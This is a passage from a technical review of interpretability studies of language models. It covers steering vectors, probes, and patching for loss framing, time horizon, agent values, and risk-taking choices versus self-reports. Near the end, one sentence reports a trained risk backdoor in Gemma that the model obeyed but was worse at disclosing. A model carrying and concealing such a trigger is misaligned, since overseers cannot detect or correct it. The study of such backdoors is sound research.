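Mráz and Shenk also did not test whether an instruction to think about the short or long term would have the same effect as the vector. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that a prompt to care only about immediate rewards raised the probability of the short-sighted answer from 0.49 to 0.81, while the vector alone raised it to 0.66. Using both raised it to 0.94. A prompt to be farsighted lowered it to 0.43, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.44. A similar comparison in Qwen3-32B, with a multiplier for each delay, would show whether the vector changes the model's choices differently from a simple instruction.

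## Signals that can be read from a model but steer it weakly or not at all

In the slot-machine experiment, a sparse-feature readout predicted bet size, but steering with it hardly changed the bets. Studies of past losses, time horizons and the value of an agent's next move have found similar gaps between reading a signal and steering with it. The model may not use the signal when it makes choices, or the steering method may be poor. The difference matters because a signal with no influence on choices cannot move a utility or discount curve.

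### Open and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the value of shares they still hold, than after a realized loss, such as selling those shares for less than they paid. Economists call this the realization effect.

Prospect theory can explain this with a change in the reference point. Suppose someone has just lost $50 and can flip a coin for another $50. While the loss is open, the flip leads either back to zero or to a loss of $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's median value function, this person flips, like the earlier chooser who gambled to avoid a sure loss of $50. Once the loss is settled, the person counts from the new balance. Winning or losing $50 on the flip now has a value of about −20 and stopping has a value of zero, so the person refuses.

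Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether earlier gains and losses affect risk-taking in 25 language models as they do in people. Each model read short stories about earlier gains or losses, then chose a next wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The answers depended on the story, but the pattern differed from people's. The models wagered more after larger settled losses than after a small one, whereas people become more careful after settling a loss.

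### A direction for settled outcomes

Walsh and Barkett then looked for the distinction inside Gemma 3 4B. They used 756 pairs of prompts about finance, budgets, casinos and other topics. In each pair, one prompt left the outcome open and the other settled it. Their contrastive vector is the average activation at layer 18 for the settled prompts minus the average for the open ones.

To test the vector as a readout, they checked how often the settled prompt in a pair scored higher along it.

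| Test prompts | Pairs | Settled prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts like those used to build the vector | 756 | 91% |
| New prompts of the same kind, written by another model | 28 | 93% |
| Prompts that ask for a wager or an investment | 324 | 81% |
| New prompts that ask for a wager or an investment | 12 | 75% |

The readout clearly works on new prompts, but it is weaker on prompts that ask for a decision. The average gap between the two versions was a third as large on the 324 decision pairs as on the held-out prompts in the first row.

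The score also had little relation to how much Gemma bet. Across all prompts, a score one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs larger, but the prompts also differed in topic and in the size of the past gain or loss. After adjusting for such features, Walsh and Barkett found a difference of 5 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero. Across pairs, the correlation between the gap in score and the gap in answers was 0.07 for wagers and 0.00 for risk levels.

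The steering test added the vector at layer 18 to the last token of each of the 648 decision prompts and to the tokens that followed. Positive doses point toward settled outcomes. The table gives the average change from the unsteered answers.

| Dose | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
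| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero at every dose. The average wager rose slightly whichever way the vector pointed. The average risk level rose with steering toward open outcomes and fell with steering toward settled ones, as the human effect predicts. But the whole range is under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, so this could easily be chance.

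### How much the null result rules out

A weak dose probably doesn't explain this result, because the strongest push should have been enough to make an open loss look settled, at least at the token where Walsh and Barkett added the vector. On the decision prompts, the settled version scored 137 higher than the open version. If this score uses a direction of length 1, the top dose of 150 slightly exceeds that natural difference. If it uses the longer, unscaled vector, even a dose of 50 is several times the difference. Walsh and Barkett also reject a weak dose as the cause, but they argue that a weak vector should still have had opposite effects at opposite doses. That argument isn't convincing, because a vector too weak to change a whole-number answer would not change it in either direction.

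But earlier tokens kept their original activations. The words that describe the loss come well before the last token, so later layers can still use them to determine whether the loss is open. Adding the vector at every position would prevent this.

Many replies also broke the required format of exactly two whole numbers. At a dose of −50, 222 of the 648 replies broke it, including almost half of the replies to prompts written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. At each dose, only 473 to 483 prompts had usable answers both with and without steering. The conclusion was the same when the analysis included only replies with exactly two numbers, but this check cannot show how the model would have answered the excluded prompts.

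Walsh and Barkett ran a positive control to test whether the vector could change Gemma's answers at all. They asked Gemma to label each story as "realized" or "paper". Steering had a small effect in the intended direction, with the share labelled "realized" at 12.0% at a dose of −100, 14.0% without steering and 19.8% at +100. However, Gemma could hardly do the task. Averaged over the three doses, it chose "realized" for 17% of the settled stories and 14% of the open ones. Some prompts also contained the instructions twice, and this test used a vector built from a larger set of prompts. The control therefore can't show whether the method would work on a judgement that Gemma makes well.

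Walsh and Barkett think the most plausible explanation is that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but does not affect the numbers Gemma writes. They also note that the direction may represent a broad contrast between open and closed matters, since the prompts included topics such as reimbursements and academic results. In either case, the most useful missing figure is the difference between unsteered Gemma's bets on the two versions of a story. If the bets are the same, even a perfect vector for settled losses should leave them unchanged.

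### The best layers for reading and steering time horizon

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, time horizon can be both read and steered, but the best layers for reading it are apparently not the best for steering it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a probe at each of the model's 36 layers to tell short-term from long-term answers that contained no time words. One pair contrasted troubleshooting with building an organisation's capabilities. Probe accuracy was about 80% at the first layer, passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26.

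They built a vector from the average activations at layer 26, scaled it to length 1, and added it at one layer at a time, from 19 to 27. To measure its effect, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to a long-term and a short-term answer to each of 20 questions. The score is the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term one. Without steering, the score was 0.17, and the table shows how much each dose raised it.

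| Steered layer | Rise at dose 20 | Rise at dose 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| 21 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| 22 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| 23 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 26 | 0.23 | not reported |
| 27 | 0.18 | not reported |

At layer 22, a dose of 50 raised the score by 1.22. Since e^1.22 is about 3.4, Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as 3.4 times higher odds for the long-term answer. But the ratio applies to the typical probability of a token, not to a choice between two options. A vector that only made strategic vocabulary more likely would also raise the ratio.

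The vector also changed free text. On 13 open questions about topics such as organisational challenges, positive doses led to more talk of resilience and redesign, while negative doses led to more talk of urgency and immediate steps. Another language model rated the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22, a dose of 50 raised the average rating by 2.2 and a dose of −50 lowered it by 4.0. At layer 26, the changes were +1.0 and −0.1. In pilot runs at a dose of 60, the text became incoherent.

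The gap between the best reading layer and the best steering layers may be smaller than it looks. The probe's test set had only 120 answers, so 99.2% accuracy means one mistake and 95% means six. At the layers that steered best, the probe made at most a few more mistakes than at layer 26. The best steering layer is also uncertain, because nobody tested layers below 19, and layer 19 tied for the highest score at a dose of 20.

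A fixed dose also becomes a smaller share of the residual stream in later layers. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) found that average activations in Qwen3-4B grow about 90-fold in length from the first layer to the last. If they grew by the same factor at each layer, the stream would be 2.5 times longer at layer 26 than at layer 19, and the effect of a dose of 20 was 2.4 times smaller at layer 26. Relative dose cannot fully explain this drop, since the effect barely declined between layers 19 and 22. Still, a fair comparison would set the dose at each layer to the same fraction of the stream's length.

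### Where the choice takes shape

Activation patching gives more direct evidence about which layers matter. The experimenter runs a model on two similar prompts that lead to different answers, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the result as

recovery = (y_patched − y_original) / (y_source − y_original),

where y is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer letters. A recovery of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the answer from the source run.

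In one pair of prompts, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It took the $20,000 when the prompt included a sentence setting an eight-month deadline, and the $500,000 otherwise. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token before the choice from the run with the deadline into the run without it. Recovery was about 0.1 at layer 20 and about 1.0 at layer 24, so by layer 24 the residual stream at this token held enough information to determine the choice.

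Across 71 prompt pairs, the most important single component was the attention step in layer 24, which moves information between tokens. Replacing its output with output from the other prompt removed about 56% of the difference between the two answers. The next most important component removed about 31%. These results make it plausible that layer 26 is a poor place to steer because the choice has largely formed by then, even though a probe can still read time horizon there.

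Rios-Sialer and colleagues also followed the choice across the few fixed tokens that end a chat model's prompt, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. They recorded activations for 4,588 prompts with time horizons from one second to five centuries and plotted the main directions of variation. At the first of the fixed tokens, the activations were ordered by time horizon, but prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped. Three tokens later, the two kinds of choice formed separate groups. They conclude that the model turns a graded horizon into a choice between two options at this boundary between turns.

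Some of that separation may come from the prompts rather than the decision. It appears even in very early layers, although copying activations from those layers had almost no effect on the answer in the patching experiment. Features of the prompt that predict the choice, such as the length of the deadline, could separate the groups before the model has compared the options. In the pair with the eight-month deadline, patching had its main effects at the deadline and around the words "I choose", which come after the turn boundary. The plots suggest where a choice becomes readable, but they don't show that the model makes the choice there.

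### A logarithmic scale for time

Gupta and Shenk studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent time horizons. Their sentences were identical except for when an event would happen, which ranged from tomorrow to 500 years from now. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of ten horizons and measured their positions along a probe direction that separates short from long horizons. The positions roughly follow

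position = a · ln(t) + b,

where t is the time in days. On this scale, going from one day to one week covers the same distance as going from ten years to seventy. Averaged over layers, the formula explains between 90.5% and 95.4% of the variation in position, depending on the model.

A line with a bend in it fits these points better than a logarithm does, because the scale levels off at horizons of several centuries. Gupta and Shenk also compared formulas by a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, treating a difference of more than six points as decisive. The bent line beat the logarithm by 11 to 20 points, while the logarithm beat simple rank order by only three to five. They regard the bend as a refinement of the logarithmic rule, which is reasonable for delays of up to ten years, the range that matters most in the money experiments.

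If a model represents delays on a logarithmic scale, steering could change its discount rate in a simple way. Adding α to a delay's position multiplies the delay t by e^(α/a), so one vector would stretch or shrink every delay by the same factor. Doubling every delay has the same effect as doubling k in the hyperbolic formula 1 + kt, or doubling the rate in the exponential formula. This follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment has shown that a model's choices work this way, and the steering results for Qwen3-32B suggest they don't. If Mráz and Shenk's long-term vector had made every delay seem longer, the model should have become less patient, but it became more patient. Their vector may instead have changed the time horizon of the model's advice.

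### Straight and curved steering

Steering normally moves activations in a straight line. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons lie along a curve in their plots. They suggest that a large dose pushes activations off this curve, which would explain the incoherent text at a dose of 60. They also warn that a two-dimensional plot of a 2,560-dimensional space can make shapes look more curved than they are.

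Gupta and Shenk moved activations between time horizons along either a straight line or a smooth curve through the average activation for each horizon, and scored how natural the resulting states were for the model. They tested seven models with prompts that either stated or implied the horizon. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the difference between the two paths was no larger than numerical noise. The curved path was clearly better only in Gemma-2-2B with implied horizons, and slightly better in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with stated horizons. The straight path was marginally better in the other two combinations.

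The representation may still be curved. The main text describes the path through the ten horizons as nearly straight in the middle layers, but according to detailed figures in an appendix, it is three to six times as long as a straight line between its ends. Position along one direction can rise regularly even on a curved path, as height does on a spiral staircase. The curvature seems to make little difference to how natural the steered states are.

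The two studies can both be right, because they pushed activations by different amounts. In the Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered, the average difference between long-term and short-term answers at layer 26 had a length of 30.3. A dose of 60 is about twice that, so it pushes activations far past those of a typical long-term answer. The paths that Gupta and Shenk compared run between horizons that occur in ordinary text. Pushing activations well outside their normal range could ruin the model's text even if the representation were straight. To show that curvature caused the damage, researchers would have to show that an equally large push along the curve leaves the text intact. Gupta and Shenk measured neither text quality nor choices, so their preference for straight-line steering also needs a behavioural test.

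### Agents that pass over the better move

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied models that make a series of decisions and found a gap between what can be read from a model and what it acts on. In one task, the model crosses a grid of 25 cells, some of them blocked, with only the cells next to its own visible. In the other, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description.

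For each possible move on the grid, they calculated the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal, given what the model had seen so far. They then trained a linear probe to predict these lengths from the model's activations. In the shop, they used 40 simulated continuations to estimate the value of clicking on a product, and trained a probe to pick the better of two products.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, the probe often identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. On the grid, this happened in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, it happened in 40% to 44% of situations, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

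The comparison favors the probe, since Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct values. The probe might also combine facts about the map into a value that the model never computes. The researchers offer some evidence against this, since the probe still ranked moves correctly when a blocked cell forced a detour and made the straight-line distance to the goal misleading. But a well-trained probe could learn some detours from the position of the blocked cells, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

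Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A second method, which Luo and colleagues call Natural Value Transport, worked more consistently. The probe predicts value from activations. The second method reverses this and learns how activations change when value changes, by choosing the matrix B that minimises

Σ w ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖².

Here Δv is a difference in value between two situations or actions, Δh is the matching difference in activations, and w is the weight given to each comparison. The last term keeps B small.

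A model with only two activations shows why the two methods can give different directions. Suppose the first activation equals the value plus some unrelated quantity, and the second equals that quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first. Steering along the probe's direction would raise the first and lower the second, even though the second doesn't depend on the value. Steering along the reversed method's direction would raise only the first, as a real increase in the value does.

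Luo and colleagues combined the two methods, using the probe to choose which action to favor and the learned change to push the model toward it. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452, so at least part of the gap in this experiment came from how the researchers steered. The steering method doesn't explain the results for settled losses or time horizon, where the vectors were already average differences in activations.

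### Wrong layer, mixed content or unused signal

If the layer is the problem, the same vector should work better at another layer. The time-horizon results fit this explanation, with the reservations about dose and test size. But Natural Value Transport had its most consistent effects in later layers, so earlier layers aren't always better. For settled losses, Walsh and Barkett tried only layer 18 and suggest repeating the test across layers 14 to 22.

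A vector can also fail because it mixes the intended signal with other content. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their vector may include features that only correlate with long-term thinking. Their probe was already 80% accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that word choice alone is enough to predict many of the labels. The layers where they found time horizon also carry unrelated information, since a probe there predicted how reliable a chain of reasoning had been with 95% accuracy. A vector with mixed content may predict the right label on every test prompt but push choices in several directions at once.

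Weak steering is hardest to fix when the model doesn't use the signal. Gupta and Shenk give an example from Pythia-12B, an older model. A probe separated short from long time horizons with 99% accuracy when the prompt stated them, but when asked to label the same prompts, the model was right only 63% of the time.

They also ranked attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, by how well a probe could read time horizon from each one and by how much each one affected the output. In most models, none of the ten most readable heads were among the ten most influential. This is a good reason not to choose steering targets by probe accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the readable heads have no effect, since they may still matter in combination.

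Patching a single direction can help to identify an unused signal. Gupta and Shenk took the activations from a short-horizon prompt and replaced only the part that lies along the time direction d:

h ← h_short + (h_long · d − h_short · d) d.

Gupta and Shenk copied only an activation's value along a single direction and compared the effect with that of copying the whole activation. Unlike ordinary steering, this uses a value that the model produces naturally, so an arbitrarily chosen steering strength can't be the reason for a weak effect. In Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-2B, the single direction accounted for a large share of the full effect in early layers and less in later ones, but other models did not show this trend. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had almost no effect at any layer, although the probe was 99% accurate. Gupta and Shenk say this could be a real property of the model or a scaling fault in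 that run.

The same test would help explain the null result for settled losses. If copying the whole activation from the settled story into the open one changed Gemma's wager but copying only the settled-outcome direction did not, the relevant information would lie outside that direction. If neither changed the wager at any layer or position, the difference between the two stories would not be affecting Gemma's bets, and there would be no realization effect for a vector to strengthen.

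## Whether steered choices match what the model says about its own risk-taking

If a steering vector raised a model's general appetite for risk, the model should take more gambles and also describe itself as more of a risk-taker. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding the same vectors to four models as they played games of chance and answered questionnaires. Most vectors changed either the choices or the self-descriptions, but not both. Vectors built from task instructions changed both, but most of their effect on choices came from cues to pick large numbers. In other experiments, a single trained vector has changed choices and self-descriptions together, so some models may have one attitude to risk that affects both but is easy to miss.

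### Two games and two questionnaires

The Columbia Card Task begins with 32 cards face down, and the player knows how many of them are loss cards. Each safe card adds points, while a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round. Kocielnik and colleagues used a version in which the player decides in advance how many cards to turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking.

The best number depends on the board. Suppose there is one loss card and the player has already turned over k safe cards. Turning over another card raises the expected score if

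g · (31 − k) > L,

where g is the gain for a safe card and L is the penalty. With a gain of 30 and a penalty of 250, a risk-neutral player turns over 23 cards. With a gain of 10, the same player stops after six.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player then loses the money earned. The models again chose a number of pumps in advance. Because the player isn't told the odds of a burst, the number chosen depends on the model's estimate of when the balloon will burst as well as on its risk attitude.

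The first questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), lists 30 activities, such as betting a day's income on a horse race or riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Respondents rate how likely they are to do each one, from 1 to 7. The second, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", which respondents rate from 1 to 5. None of the statements mentions risk, so Kocielnik and colleagues combined the five trait scores into the profile typical of risk-takers, high in extraversion and openness and low in neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

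The researchers read the probability of each possible number in a single pass instead of having the models write out their answers. For the games, the score is the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum (more than 16 cards). For the questionnaires, it is the log-odds of a high rating against a low one.

### Nine ways to build a risk direction

The nine methods fall into four families, which differ in the material that defines the direction.

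| Family | Methods | Example from the risk-taking side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" |
| Own choices | 2 | Boards on which the model tends to turn over many cards |
| Risk descriptions | 3 | Someone who goes skydiving without hesitation |
| Personality descriptions | 2 | Someone who is outgoing, curious and careless |

Most of the vectors are contrastive. One own-choice method uses a probe's weights instead, and one personality method adds separate vectors for the five traits.

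The models were chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Kocielnik and colleagues steered roughly every second layer in the middle of each model, at every token:

h ← h + α · σ · v.

Here v has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along v, measured separately for each test. The standard dose α was 1. The effect of a vector is its swing, the score at +α minus the score at −α. Like Zhu and colleagues' steerability measure, the swing can't distinguish a bias from a new attitude to risk.

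For comparison, the researchers added eight random directions to each model and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. Each result is an average over 20 conditions with different layers, wordings of the source material and unrelated personas in the prompt.

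Values in these units are large because random vectors hardly changed the answers, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a dramatic change in behaviour. The typical own-choice vector had an effect of 42 units, but one such vector changed the card score by 0.85 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of turning over more than half the cards from about 40% to 60%.

### Vectors that moved only one of the two

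The table shows the effects of steering on choices and self-reports. Each case in the second column is one combination of method, model and game, and uses the game-specific version of the vector where one existed.

| Family | Cases with a clear effect on choices | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
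| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality descriptions | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The two kinds of description together had no clear effect on choices in any of 40 cases, but they had a clear effect on self-reports in 31. For example, a description of a thrill-seeker made a model call itself more of a risk-taker but did not make it turn over more cards. Own-choice vectors had strong effects on choices but weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports.

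The medians of 0.7 and 0.4 are slightly above zero, so descriptions may have shifted choices a little toward risk, but many random vectors had effects at least as large.

Kocielnik and colleagues raised the steering strength α to 8, but the average effect of descriptions on choices never exceeded 1.3 units. At the higher strengths, a few individual cases passed the threshold, some in the wrong direction. Three of the description vectors made Qwen turn over fewer cards.

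The researchers also gave the models the same texts as prompts. A prompt typically had 11 times the effect of the matching vector at the standard steering dose. Even so, choices accounted for only 15% of a typical description's combined effect on choices and questionnaire answers, compared with 51% for task instructions. Weak steering therefore can't explain why descriptions mainly changed questionnaire answers.

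### From cards to balloons

A vector that changed a general attitude to risk, or a single utility curve, should affect both games. Kocielnik and colleagues built own-choice vectors from each game and tested them on the other game. The table gives the size of each effect in log-odds.

| Vector | Effect in its own game | Effect in the other game |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cards | 0.85 | 0.12 |
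| Difference of means, balloons | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| Probe, cards | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Probe, balloons | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Across both methods and all four models, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 13%. The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets also failed to transfer, making risky investments less common.

This is strong evidence that the own-choice vectors do not represent a general attitude to risk, but weaker evidence that the models lack one, because of how the vectors were built. The card vectors contrast boards on which the model turns over many cards with boards on which it turns over few. The model's attitude to risk is presumably the same on every board, and the boards differ mostly in how good they are. As in the earlier example, even a risk-neutral player turns over 23 cards on one board and six on another. The card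 vectors may therefore represent how good the board is, which would have little relevance in a balloon game.

Zhu and colleagues' map of gambles has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues partly avoid it by using adjusted bet shares. The equivalent adjustment for the card game would be to compare bold and cautious choices on the same board.

The dosing method may also have reduced transfer. Activations probably vary more along a card vector when the model reads card boards than when it reads about balloons. That would make σ smaller in the balloon game, so the same vector would push the model less. Tests at higher doses would show how much this matters, but Kocielnik and colleagues report transfer only at the standard dose.

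The balloon scores are also less reliable than the card scores. The models rarely began a reply to the balloon prompt with a bare number, so only about 4% of their probability fell on valid answers, compared with 98% for the card game. This can't explain all of the poor transfer, since balloon vectors also failed in the card game.

Even within one game, the experiment cannot show whether steering changed the model's utility curve. The score measures only whether the model chooses more than half the maximum, and a constant bias toward large numbers would raise the score on every board. A board where safe cards add no points would be a simple test for this bias, because turning over a card could then lose points but never gain them.

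### Taking risks or picking large numbers

Only the vectors derived from task instructions changed both choices and self-reports. These vectors may partly reflect a preference for large numbers, since "Flip as many cards as possible" asks for a large number as well as for risk. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control directions from superficial features of the games and questionnaires. One contrasts instructions to turn over many cards and few cards. Another contrasts choosing large and small numbers in everyday questions, such as how many copies to print.

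The control directions for the games steered them well, although none was built from text about risk or reward. The direction for turning over many cards changed card choices by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the vector from the instruction to take maximum risks. In the balloon game, a direction for making many pumps had an effect of 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the vector from the matching risk instruction.

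Kocielnik and colleagues then removed the control directions from each steering vector before adding it to the model:

v ← v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together span the twelve controls. After this, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, and own-choice vectors kept 74%. The loss came mainly from the quantity cues. Removing a direction for the rating format, or one for card-game vocabulary with the quantity held fixed, cost the instruction vectors nothing.

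The 32% figure is uncertain, with a range of 18% to 47%. It gives more weight to precisely measured cases, and dividing the average effect after removal by the average before gives only 14%. With either figure, the remaining effect on choices was within the range produced by random vectors at every dose. About two thirds of the effect on self-reports remained.

However, the removal may also take out some of the model's actual preference for risk, because taking more risk means choosing a larger number in both games. Asking how many cards to leave face down would avoid this problem, since a preference for risk would lower the model's answer and a bias toward large numbers would raise it.

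A vector can be almost at right angles to a confound and still get most of its effect from that confound. In one comparison, removing 5% of an instruction vector's length eliminated 59% of its effect.

### What the questionnaires picked up

A higher questionnaire score is not clear evidence of a new attitude to risk. Every item in DOSPERT counts a high rating as more risk-taking, so a bias toward large numbers would also raise the score. The personality inventory is less vulnerable to this bias because agreeing with 16 of its 44 statements lowers the score for the trait they measure. Even on that inventory, vectors for choosing large quantities changed the risk profile by 0.11 to 0.29, compared with 0.15 to 0.44 for the steering vectors.

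One of the risk-description methods raised the profile for the wrong reason. The researchers had each model answer everyday questions as a bold or a cautious character, then took the difference between the average activations. Adding this vector raised all five personality scores, including conscientiousness, which is usually low in people who take risks. The model had become more willing to endorse any trait, and the combined score rose because openness rose the most.

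The risk-description vectors also didn't affect answers about risk more than answers about personality. Their median effect was 5.8 units on DOSPERT and 7.1 on the personality inventory. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed what these vectors shared with the personality and task-instruction vectors, the risk-description vectors kept about 7% of their effect on self-reports. They may therefore mostly change the model's broad style of self-description.

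The vectors that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports. Removing either group's directions from the other left 92% to 102% of the original effect. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that choices and self-reports respond to largely separate directions. They also showed that steering can push a model's choices and self-reports opposite ways. But perpendicular vectors alone are weak evidence of separate attitudes because, as they note, a search for vectors that make a model write code found hundreds that were nearly perpendicular to one another and all had the same effect.

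### Trained vectors that change both

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, gives a very different result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options without labelling those options as risky. When asked afterwards how they approached lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a case of models knowing something about their own workings.

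In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They compared what the additional weights contributed at 40 tokens, 20 from a training question and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions all lay along nearly the same line. In effect, fine-tuning had taught the model to add a constant steering vector.

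They then trained a steering vector directly, with no other change to the model. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until the model chose the risky options, or the safe ones, in the training questions. They added it only at the last token before the answer. The model's self-description changed to match its choices about as well as it did after fine-tuning. The method worked best around layer 22.

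Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found the same kind of self-description in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100. After they trained it on risky choices, all the answers they scored were consistent with the training. A trained vector gave the same result, as did a vector extracted from the change fine-tuning made to the activations. These scores cover only self-descriptions, so they don't show how much the vectors changed the model's choices.

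In a second model, Bozoukov and colleagues compared vectors for risky choices with vectors for writing insecure code. The insecure-code vectors produced the risk-seeking self-description only 10% to 11% of the time, so the risk vectors do more than make a model report bad behavior in general. Gambling and insecure code have little in common, though, so a test with a different kind of risk would be more informative.

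The model's self-descriptions may not reflect self-knowledge. The direction that Wang and colleagues recovered from a model trained to be safe pushed it toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A vector that makes cautious answers more likely across many questions would change both the model's choices and its self-descriptions. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers reworded ten questions about the model's risk attitude to remove any reference to the model, and the effect was much the same. This result fits a general pull toward risk or safety better than introspection. However, whether choices and self-descriptions share an attitude depends less on introspection than on whether one vector changes both.

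Models' choices also sometimes fail to match their self-descriptions. When Wang and colleagues trained the risk backdoor into Gemma, the trained models' choices followed the trigger almost perfectly, but these models were worse than the original at reporting that a trigger existed.

### Why trained and extracted vectors may differ

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a weak link between the original model's choices and its self-reports. That may happen when training changes many weights, but it doesn't explain how the trained vectors affect both, because adding a vector to an unchanged model cannot create a new link. At least in Gemma, some direction must already influence both choices and self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues did not test a Gemma model, so the results could differ because of the models as well as the methods.

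Part of the explanation may be how each method selects a direction. Extraction averages all the differences between two sets of prompts, including those that don't affect the output, while training keeps only what changes the choices. Wang and colleagues propose that models already contain general representations of concepts such as risk, which many later computations use, and that training finds them.

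The variety of the training questions probably matters too. One question is a choice between a post that will certainly get 100 likes and a post that will get either 1,000 or none. The rewards and the letter labeling the risky option vary across questions, so a fixed vector can fit them only through something they share, which is most likely risk. Card boards all come from one game and all require a number as the answer, so a vector can separate them without representing risk in general.

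A vector's direction doesn't reliably predict its effect. Wang and colleagues compared trained and extracted vectors on a task in which the model learns what a code name stands for, such as a function that divides by four. They extracted a vector by subtracting the average activation for the code name from the average for the real name. This vector steered well in early layers but pointed in a very different direction from the trained one. Retraining from different random starting points also produced quite different vectors. In the early version of the risk experiment, the trained vector and the one recovered from fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

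The tests also differed, since a direct question about preferring risk or safety is much closer to the training questions than a rating of how likely one is to bet on horses. None of these experiments tested a trained vector on the card game, the balloon game or DOSPERT. A further experiment could train one vector on card choices and another on a broad mix of gambles, then test both on all four measures. This would show whether the training method or the variety of the questions explains the difference in results.

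Training can also make a model's choices follow a written description, which steering with descriptions failed to do. Dhoot and colleagues trained models to behave like copies of themselves whose prompt described a risk-averse character. In three of the four models, the expressed attitudes to risk clearly shifted along with the choices. The comparison with steering is rough, because the description included an exact utility function and the training covered 960 decision situations.

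The same training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. A shift in the utility curve could produce this side effect. On the curve that Dhoot and colleagues used, $1,000 is worth only about 1.6 times as much as $100, so there is less reason to wait for the larger sum. A general preference for safe options would have the same effect if the model treated later rewards as less certain.

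### One risk attitude or several

People don't have a single attitude to risk either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite 2002 research by Weber and colleagues, which found that people's willingness to take risks varies between areas of life such as money, health and recreation. In a large 2017 study, Frey and colleagues found a general factor in risk preference alongside these differences. Different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

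The steering results look similar to the human ones. Vectors that changed self-reports overlapped, while own-choice vectors hardly worked outside their own game. Poor transfer between the card and balloon games is therefore no reason to think that models are stranger than people. But the similarity may be partly superficial. Human scores contain a lot of noise, which lowers correlations between tasks even when the same attitude to risk underlies them. The model scores come directly from probabilities, so sampling noise cannot explain the 7%. The human studies also compare different people, whereas steering compares one model with itself. People who are bold at cards might tend to be bold with balloons even if no single change to a person's brain would affect both.

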